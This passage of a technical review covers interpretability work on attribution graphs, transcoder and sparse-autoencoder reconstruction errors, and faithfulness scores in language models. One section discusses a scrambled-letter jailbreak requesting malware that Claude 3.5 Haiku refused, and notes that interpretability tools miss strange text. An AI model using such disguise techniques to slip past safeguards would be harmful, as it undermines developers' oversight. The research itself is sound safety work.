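They also measured path length directly, counting only paths that start at tokens. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contains a chain of length seven consisting only of features for Copenhagen. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain.

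Such chains are common because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer in many models. Each layer divides the stream by its overall size before reading it, so information that stays the same size makes up a smaller share of what later layers read. The model therefore has to keep amplifying information that later layers use, and a per-layer transcoder has to represent each amplification with a new feature. If errors supplied a fifth of the input at each step, a seven-step chain would pass on only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what started at the token. Ameisen and colleagues also describe "chain-breaking", in which the transcoder lacks a feature for one step, so a reader can't trace the path any further back.

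In a comparison of transcoders on 260 short texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change tested. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. Part of the cross-layer advantage comes from shorter paths, which the original model may or may not take.

### How pruning changes the scores

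The scores so far apply to complete graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score. They chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable. The software that Hanna and colleagues describe uses the same thresholds by default.

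The 80% is only loosely a share of the effect on the output, because the sum counts a path's influence once for each node on it. In the worked example, the influences of all the nodes feeding into L sum to 2.25, and A, B and x account for 1.77, or 79%. Adding the largest error, which has an influence of 0.20, would take the sum past 80%, so the published pseudocode would delete all three errors. The pruned graph would contain only x, A, B and L, even though 48% of the influence on L comes from errors. Error nodes are especially easy to lose, since there is one for every layer and position and each may have little influence on its own.

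How the scores treat deleted nodes therefore matters. If B were dropped from the example and the remaining inputs to L were rescaled to sum to 1, the replacement score would be 0.40 and the completeness score 0.60. These scores would barely reflect the loss of most of what had explained the output. Ameisen and colleagues instead count deleted nodes as errors, which gives a replacement score of 0.16 and a completeness score of 0.30. Deleting a feature then lowers the scores, while deleting an error node leaves them unchanged.

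They show the cost on another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts lower completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 reduces it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 reduces it by 0.12. The default setting makes the graph much easier to read, but on average 30% of a node's input, weighted by influence, then comes from errors or deleted features. The table does not include replacement scores. If the average path in the default graph had two edges, a completeness score of 0.70 would correspond to a replacement score of 0.40.

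Computing every edge before pruning can take too much time for long prompts. Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph starting from the output, computing inputs only for the most influential nodes found so far. When estimating influence, they treat any node whose inputs they haven't yet computed as an error. Stopping early therefore affects the estimate in much the same way as pruning.

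Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced the method on open models with a slightly different rule. When they delete a feature, they add its outgoing effects to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so the effects of a deleted feature and an existing error can cancel. Suppose A is deleted in the worked example, and the error feeding L is at A's layer and position. A's −2 and the error's +2 then sum to zero, and L appears to get all its input from B. The completeness score is 0.50, compared with 0.375 if A counts as a separate error node. The replacement score is 0 in both cases.

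A researcher who wants a small graph can train the transcoder to have few active features, or allow more and prune the weak ones afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues also compared these methods using cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2, and found that combining them gave higher replacement scores than either alone for the same final size. They estimate that the transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants to keep.

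### Recent scores on an eight-billion-parameter model

The most recent figures come from Zhuo and colleagues, who trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and compared four rules for deciding which features are active on a token. JumpReLU, the rule Ameisen and colleagues used, activates a feature if its input exceeds a threshold learned in training. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, though the transcoder itself is still cross-layer. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features across all layers, so some layers can have more than others. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features over a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards.

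| Rule | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The reconstruction error here is the fraction of variance in the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not explain, averaged over layers. Both scores are averages over the same 100 held-out prompts, a mixture of ordinary text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82%. The token also had to be fairly rare and could not appear earlier in the prompt. They calculated influence only on the most likely token.

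Even with the best rule, 38% of the influence on the output starts at errors. The completeness score of 0.90 looks better because it describes a single step, and the average path here has about four edges. On the telephone prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had almost the same replacement score (0.61) but a completeness score of only 0.80, and its paths were about half as long. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so this comparison doesn't show which transcoder is better.

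Of the four rules, JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more paths that avoid errors. A researcher can thus raise the score by making the graph bigger and harder to read, so replacement scores need to be compared at similar numbers of active features. With the same number of active features, Cross-Layer TopK has an average score of 0.617 and Per-Layer TopK 0.577, though these averages come without error bars. The differences in completeness are very small.

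The error varies by layer. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoder leaves about 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK moves features from the last layers to the middle ones, but this reduces the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Features in those layers also tend to be abstract and hard to label, so a graph is likely to be weakest in the layers where readers most need help.

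A lower reconstruction error doesn't always raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues found that, among transcoders of the same design, those with lower reconstruction error usually have higher replacement scores. They also tried adding a skip connection, a linear route from the MLP's input to its output that bypasses the features. In GPT-2, this reduced the reconstruction error but generally lowered the replacement score. They think the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Those errors can help reproduce the MLP's output, but their influence still counts as error in the score.

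Fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders had a similar result. The training aimed to bring the replacement model's predictions, without error terms, closer to the original model's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore imitate the original's output better while more of the influence in its attribution graphs comes from errors. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of their graphs contain too many error nodes to trace the important circuits at all.

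### Checking whether the edges add up

Another way to look for missing effects is to check whether the edges in a graph still sum to the right total. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, do this for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Each of their graphs explains the activity of one feature at one denoising step, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, instead of a whole image. If h is the input to that feature before its activation function, and b collects the constant terms, then

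h − b = sum of all edges into the feature

These edges come from earlier features, reconstruction errors and the model's input embeddings. The equation holds exactly in the full graph. Once some edges are removed, its two sides differ by the conservation residual, which Mazur and colleagues use to measure the graph's completeness.

The residual measures only what went missing while researchers built and pruned the graph. Reconstruction errors are among the terms in the sum, so the residual doesn't measure the same thing as the scores for language models. A graph whose edges all came from error nodes would have a residual of zero. In the worked example, the inputs to L add up exactly, although errors account for 48% of the influence on it.

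Mazur and colleagues limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes through the network, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Because of this limit, they never compute the inputs to many features. They add up the edges from those features in separate "truncation-error" nodes, which preserves nearly all of the total. They also merge the copies of a feature at different positions in the image. This reduces a typical graph from around 10,000 nodes to fewer than 1,000 without changing the total, but it can hide positive and negative effects that cancel between positions.

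Pruning then removes more than half of the remaining nodes and about nine tenths of the edges. Unlike the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues, it never deletes reconstruction-error nodes. On average, it increases the relative error in the sum by about four percentage points, which is small for such a large reduction. The sum also depends on how much the deleted effects cancel each other out, so this increase doesn't mean that only 4% of the computation is missing.

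Because the total is signed, the relative size of a residual can overstate or understate how much input is missing. Suppose that a feature receives +6, −5.7 and +0.2, which sum to 0.5. Dropping the edge of 0.2 leaves a residual equal to 40% of this small total, but that edge is less than 2% of the unsigned input, the sum of the edges' absolute values. In the worked example, dropping both A's edge of −2 and the error's edge of +2 into L removes 40% of the unsigned input, but the residual is zero because the remaining edge from B still gives the correct total of 6.

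## A refused request whose graph is mostly error nodes

An average score can hide how large the gaps are on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a simple jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The prompt requested malicious software, with its letters out of order and capitals in odd places. Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused, and the attribution graph for this prompt doesn't show why.

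The graph contains refusal-related features, which are active on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, but it doesn't show what activated them. In their study of the same model, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular kinds of harmful content, which feed into more general "harmful request" features. The graph of the scrambled request shows no such path. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so tracing back from the refusal stops there.

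The model may have unscrambled the words and recognised a request for malware. Alternatively, it may have refused because garbled text looks like a jailbreak, without working out what the text asked for. In that case, it would probably also refuse a harmless question garbled in the same way. A researcher could test this, but the graph gives no reason to expect either result.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text and the transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity on it poorly. More generally, they say that their dictionaries (the sets of features that a transcoder or SAE learns) are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) give an example in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features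 for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features.

The explanation is reasonable, but it points to a problem with using graphs to study jailbreaks. People who write jailbreaks often choose strange text on purpose, and transcoders are least reliable on strange text.

Ameisen and colleagues defend the method by noting that they found interesting mechanisms in their other examples despite the error nodes. They also say the circuits they describe are only partial. This is a good defence of claims that a mechanism exists. If a path runs through features, and suppressing those features changes the output as predicted, the path is probably real even if other parts of the computation pass through error nodes.

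This defence is much weaker for claims that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other poems or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words. They likewise say that finding no sign of dangerous reasoning would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, since there is a significant chance that their methods would have missed it.

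### How often tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so about three quarters of their attempts fell short. They say the rate is hard to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. The failures include every kind, such as cases where attention did the important computation, so the figure doesn't show how often error nodes were the cause. Even in the successful cases, the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

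Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed the method in August 2025, after several groups had reproduced it on open models. Lindsey and colleagues write in the review that error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for tracing in many cases. They don't give a failure rate, although users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then. Their examples are mostly short, ordinary prompts given to small models, such as one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, so the problem seems unlikely to be limited to scrambled text.

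### What the error contains

Researchers often call the part of a model's activity that a dictionary misses "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that different papers use the term for different quantities. The most common is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 10% means the dictionary explains 90% of the variance.

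The error could consist mainly of concepts that a larger dictionary would learn, or of something that no dictionary of this kind can represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two. They used published SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error, e(x) = x − SAE(x), from the activation x itself, leaving aside a constant term. This divides the error into two parts:

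linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e(x) − Bx

The split might be informative because a missing feature tends to produce linear error. Suppose an activation contains 4 units along a direction for "medicine" and 3 units along a perpendicular direction for "question", and the SAE has no feature for "question". The error is then 3 units in the "question" direction. A matrix that keeps only this direction will predict the error exactly, on this input and on any other.

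Suppose the SAE has a "question" feature but ignores any activation below 1 unit. If x contains 0.8 units in the feature's direction, the error is 0.8, but if it contains 3 units, the error is 0. No matrix can predict the error from x in both cases, so part of the error is nonlinear even though the SAE has learned the concept. Nonlinear error can also come from structure in the activations that isn't a sum of separate directions.

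Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. They summarize it as predicting about half of the variance in the error vector, but the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The error's size was easier to predict than its direction. A linear formula usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, but did worse in the first and last few layers.

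B did more than correct a known bias in the Gemma SAEs, whose reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. A matrix could reduce the error by stretching the reconstructions, but if B had done only that, the linear error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

### What a larger dictionary leaves behind

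To see what happens as dictionaries grow, Engels and colleagues measured how much of the activation remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx)

R² is the share of the variance in x that the combined prediction explains, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same, while the linear error shrank. In other layers the nonlinear error also fell a little, but there were fewer SAEs to compare. If the trend continues, a larger dictionary will learn more of the missing features but still leave a fixed amount of error.

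Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's error on that token.

Allowing more features to be active reduced the nonlinear error, but a graph with more active features is harder to read. A better encoder helped less. When Engels and colleagues kept the features' directions fixed and used a search algorithm to choose the active features, the total FVU fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear part stayed almost unchanged.

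They suggest that nonlinear error may be fundamentally different from linear error. Direct comparisons offer some support, but the differences are small. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. The scaling result is stronger evidence, but it does little to explain what the nonlinear part is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the origin of the constant error in published scaling curves as unresolved. For example, approximating curved structure in the activations more closely would require more features, but that alone does not mean the error must level off above zero.

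For circuit graphs, the more important finding is that the model uses both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the SAE's error. Engels and colleagues inserted the SAE's reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B, added back one part of the error or the other, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Each part repaired the damage roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error is not just noise that later layers ignore.

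Researchers might, in principle, be able to trace some of the error to earlier features. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and the components in between predicted 6% to 10% of the total error. Connecting error nodes to earlier features through such relationships would still leave most of the error unexplained.

These experiments used SAEs for the residual stream. The error nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs come from a transcoder for MLP outputs, so the proportions may differ.

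### Dictionaries for one kind of text

If much of the error consists of missing features, a dictionary should do better when it covers fewer subjects. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples containing 50 million tokens. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, the set of general SAEs that Engels and colleagues had used for the same models.

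The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and the model's predictions degraded less when it ran on their reconstructions. Their features were also more specialised. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis or hair cells in the ear, while typical Gemma Scope features on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often" or "used". A matrix could predict less of the remaining error, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had learned many of the features a general dictionary lacks.

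O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but their results are harder to interpret than this suggests. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. They define this as a share of the whole activation, not of the remaining error, so a higher value would mean more nonlinear error in total. Specialised training seems to have dealt with the missing features but not the nonlinear error.

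In earlier work, SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on conversations did. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had refusal features but lacked features for the scrambled words. Training on scrambled text might well have provided some, but a researcher would have to know beforehand that such text would matter, and the words may be disguised differently in the next jailbreak.

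### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Wes Gurnee found in 2024, as Engels and colleagues recount, that SAE reconstruction errors do more harm than random changes of the same size to a model's activations. He replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction, and then with a random vector at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction affected the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. He called the errors pathological because they seemed especially harmful even though the SAE was trained to reduce distance.

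Later tests gave reason to doubt the comparison. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random vector mostly points in directions that the model seldom uses, so later layers may hardly respond to it. Lee and Heimersheim, among others, used a more realistic baseline by changing the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the excess harm disappeared with this kind of baseline.

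In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors to different lengths to see how the model responded. For ordinary SAEs, the model responded similarly to the errors and to random perturbations with the same statistics as real activations. In both cases, the output barely changed when the perturbation was small, then changed more and more as it grew.

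*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a related experiment that gradually moved one activation towards either a second real activation or the SAE's reconstruction of that second activation, and recorded when the effect on the model suddenly grew. The results were almost identical, but the jump came slightly later for reconstructions, which suggests that they had lost a little information.

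SAE errors are thus not unusually harmful compared with similar changes to a model's activations. But those similar changes are differences between real activations, which the model uses to distinguish one text from another. An error node may therefore carry the same sort of information as the features around it.

### Massive activations

The usual way to report the size of the error can also mislead. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream have enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of the text. These values, called massive activations, depend little on the text's content and attract attention from later tokens.

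Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how such values distort the variance explained. They trained SAEs on ten open models and calculated the first principal component (PC1) of the activations, which is the single direction along which they vary most. In the middle layers, this direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan call everything outside it the content. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the total error is a weighted average:

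FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, because a large error there would be very costly in training. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

FVU(content) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. An SAE for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained, which is about 0.04% of the total. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would explain about 99.89%.

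PC1 is useful to the model, which relies on massive activations to direct attention. But these activations are similar from one text to the next, so reconstructing them does little to explain why the model chose one word over another. Most prompt-specific information has to be in the content, and the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content unexplained, depending on the model.

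Massive activations also affect which features look important. Many different sets of features can add up to the same PC1, as long as their other parts cancel out, and each SAE training run finds its own set. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing one of these features worsens predictions mostly because the other parts no longer cancel out. A feature can therefore seem vital to the model when its importance depends largely on how that SAE happened to train.

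To fix this, they remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then reappeared in another run. The content error fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The correction makes the dictionary more stable and the score less misleading, but much of the content remains unexplained.

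The size of the effect varies. Delisle and Tan trained fairly small dictionaries on Wikipedia text, and Qwen is their most extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, a published set of SAEs, the error outside PC1 is only about 2.1 times the total error. Rescaling activations before training substantially reduces the effect in some other published dictionaries. Ignoring the first token cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share remains at 99.7%.

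These experiments also concern the residual stream, but the formula applies to any set of vectors. When a transcoder gets a very good reconstruction score, researchers therefore also need to check whether one direction dominates the vectors it reconstructs.

### Why variance explained is a poor guide to an output

Removing PC1 corrects for one dominant direction, but the corrected score still measures only how closely the activations are reconstructed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures the distance between activations, not whether a particular piece of information can still be recovered from the reconstruction.

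Suppose that activations vary by plus or minus 10 along a direction for the topic of a text, and by plus or minus 1 along a direction that decides between "he" and "she". The variances are 100 and 1, so an SAE that captures the topic perfectly and misses the other direction explains 99% of the variance. But its reconstruction leaves out the information that determines which pronoun the model predicts.

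The score can also overstate how much the graph leaves out. Researchers train end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output, instead of only reconstructing the original activation closely. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments on GPT-2, these SAEs had large reconstruction errors but little effect on the output. The model hardly responded to changes in the directions of those errors until researchers made the changes larger, and then the effect rose steeply.

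At the scale of a commercial model, reconstruction errors that seem modest can make predictions much worse. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment that ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that with a fixed number of active features in the middle layers, variance explained rose as models grew larger, while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well. Variance explained rose partly because the activations themselves varied more. The log presents this as a common situation, not a general law.

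A good score doesn't show that the features reflect something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for versions with random weights, which have activations to reconstruct but have learned nothing about language. In many settings, the two groups had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatically written descriptions fitted the features.

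Variance explained is still useful for comparing similar dictionaries on similar text, where it usually agrees with the replacement score. Engels and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, larger parts of the error harmed the model's predictions more on average.

Variance explained is much less useful for judging the explanation of a single output. It is an average over many tokens, most of them ordinary, so a dictionary with an excellent average could still fail on almost every token of a scrambled request. It also measures each layer separately, whereas an output depends on paths through many layers. To judge a particular graph, researchers have to calculate its replacement score, or remove the error terms and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

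## Subject-verb agreement: what happens when the error terms are removed

We can test directly whether a model needs the error terms by deleting them and seeing what it can still do. Two groups have tried this on subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to be plural to agree with "girls", even though "assistants" is nearer.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues developed the method on Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers. They used four kinds of sentence, in which the subject and verb were next to each other ("The parents are"), together inside a relative clause, separated by a relative clause, or separated by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have"). They paired each sentence with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

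### Features and errors as nodes

A sparse feature circuit is built from SAEs instead of transcoders. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the output of each attention layer and MLP layer, and one for the residual stream after each layer. An SAE's features and its error term add up exactly to the original activation, so researchers can treat both as steps in the model's computation without changing its output.

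Each feature and each error has a separate node at every token position. An error node is much larger than a feature node because it holds a whole vector, which is 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. The error changes whenever something earlier in the model changes, and it can have incoming edges from features and other errors, unlike the error nodes in an attribution graph, which have no incoming edges. A researcher can therefore see what affects an error, but not what it represents.

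Marks and colleagues measure the importance of a node by its indirect effect. Take the sentence "The teacher" and its partner "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a node with activation a, the indirect effect is

IE(a) = m("The teacher", with a set to its value on "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

A large value means that changing this one node moves the model a long way towards "are".

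Calculating this exactly takes a new run of the model for every node, and each SAE has 32,768 features. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every node at once from the gradient, which is how fast m changes when a changes slightly:

IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a on the partner − a on the original)

The estimate can fail where the effect of a levels off. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that a is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for one third of the distance and zero for the rest, so with enough points the estimate is the correct ⅓ × (0 − 3) = −1. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated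 effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* keeps the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and then does the same for edges. An edge in these circuits gives the effect of one node on the final output through the next node, whereas an edge in an attribution graph gives the effect of one node on the next.

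### Removing the errors

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness by mean ablation, but only from layer 2 onwards. Earlier layers mostly recognise particular words, and a circuit found on one set of sentences will lack nodes for words that appear only in another. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the circuit recognises words.

Fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing every error node severely damaged performance and limited how high faithfulness could go, however many features were added. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage, so most of the damage came from removing those in the residual stream.

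Reconstruction quality, as researchers usually measure it, would not have predicted this. Marks and colleagues also replaced activations with their reconstructions at one layer at a time and recorded how much the model's average loss on the next token rose. The ranges below cover the six layers:

| SAE trained on | Variance left unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
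| MLP outputs | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual-stream SAEs reconstruct their activations about as well as the attention and MLP SAEs, but their errors do far more harm. This is probably because an attention or MLP output is only one of the terms added to the residual stream, so information lost in its reconstruction may still be available to later layers from the other terms. The residual stream is the sum of these terms, so whatever its reconstruction loses at a position is missing from everything computed there afterwards.

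The features were as necessary as the errors. Removing a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. Features and errors thus behave like the two inputs of an AND gate. Both are needed, so each can look responsible for the whole effect. The faithfulness of a circuit without its errors therefore doesn't measure how much the features contribute. The replacement score divides influence between features and errors, but it can't be used to tell whether one is useless without the other.

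Marks and colleagues also drew a circuit small enough to read, for agreement across a relative clause. It has 86 nodes, including some error terms, and they summarise it as a simple procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote verbs that match. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and carry the information about the subject to the end of the clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model treats the two constructions alike. The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves out most of the model's behaviour. The circuits that reproduce most of that behaviour are larger.

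Error terms seem to matter less for some tasks. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier largely learned gender. On balanced data, its predictions matched people's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed those. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell to 54%, close to chance. Because they removed only features, the error terms can't have carried much of the gender information the classifier was using.

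### An average that hid two groups of prompts

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, repeated the agreement experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, using published SAEs. They studied only sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. They did the work at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and describe the results as preliminary and partial.

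As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual-stream errors did much more damage than removing the attention and MLP errors. Before looking into why, the group examined the faithfulness scores of individual prompts. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the mean score was 0.833, but many prompts scored far below 0 or far above 1.

Most of these came from sentences on which the model scored the two verb forms almost equally. The faithfulness ratio's denominator is close to zero on such prompts, so a few of them can dominate the mean when researchers average the ratios from individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues did for the indirect-object circuit.

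Kutsyk and colleagues then kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model's logit difference in favour of the right verb was above 4. The mean score fell to 0.526, and the scores now formed two groups, with the circuit working well on about half the prompts and failing almost completely on the rest. The nodes may describe one way the model handles these sentences and miss another, but the study doesn't identify what distinguishes the two groups.

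We can't attribute the whole fall from 0.833 to 0.526 to outliers, because the filter also removed two thirds of the sentences, and the remaining ones may differ in other ways. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of averages, which is much less sensitive to a few near-zero denominators, so their scores for Pythia-70M don't necessarily have the same problem. However, a ratio of averages would hide the existence of two groups of prompts just as well.

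### Removing errors and restoring features

In the Gemma circuit, the most important errors at the last word of the clause form a chain. Up to layer 17, error nodes mostly affect other error nodes. The error at layer 17 has a strong edge to a feature at layer 18 that represents a plural subject. After layer 18, the errors matter much less. Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that the errors were intermediate steps in computing the plural-subject feature.

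If so, the model should recover when the plural-subject feature is set back to the value it had before the errors were removed. Replacing all the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, except in the final two layers, lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone wasn't enough to reverse this. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

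The post's opening summary describes the damage as completely mitigated, which is too strong for most of these results. The only variant to reach 1.0 set the errors to zero instead of their averages and restored 100 features. The group found this surprising, since zeros should be further from what the model normally encounters.

The experiment gives good evidence that much of the errors' effect runs through a few dozen features in two neighbouring layers. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 brought no recovery, so the choice of features matters. But the experiment doesn't show what the errors contained, because restoring a feature puts the right information back into the model regardless. The results would look the same if an error held an ordinary plural feature that the SAEs had missed, and that feature activated the ones at layer 18.

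Removing the error terms from a few neighbouring layers at a time usually did limited damage, but removing them from all eight layers from 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Other components may compensate for a small loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2, which would make it hard to find a single error term that matters most.

### What the errors might contain

The simplest explanation is that the errors contain features the SAEs never learned. Kutsyk and colleagues call this possibility boring but accept that it fits the restoration results. It would also explain why recovery was incomplete, since a missing feature could affect the output by routes that bypass layers 18 and 19. They doubt it mainly because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss the same thing. Agreement is very common in text, so the features that track it should be among the easier ones to learn.

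They prefer an explanation they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each add part of a feature. An SAE trained on one layer detects the feature only once enough parts are in place, and until then the partial versions end up in the error. This would explain the long chain of errors and its sudden end at layer 18. But the hypothesis first involved one such feature and now requires about 25. They tried to test it by training a dictionary shared by several layers, which might represent the partial versions directly, but the training didn't work well enough for the dictionary to be usable.

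A reader objected in the discussion below the post that an MLP might fail to compute the plural feature just because removing the errors gives later layers activations unlike those they normally receive. This could happen even if the errors contain no information for the MLP to decode. One result counts against this as a full explanation. When the researchers replaced an error with its value on the partner sentence, the model shifted towards the other verb form. The replacement is a real error from a nearly identical sentence, so the shift suggests that errors carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

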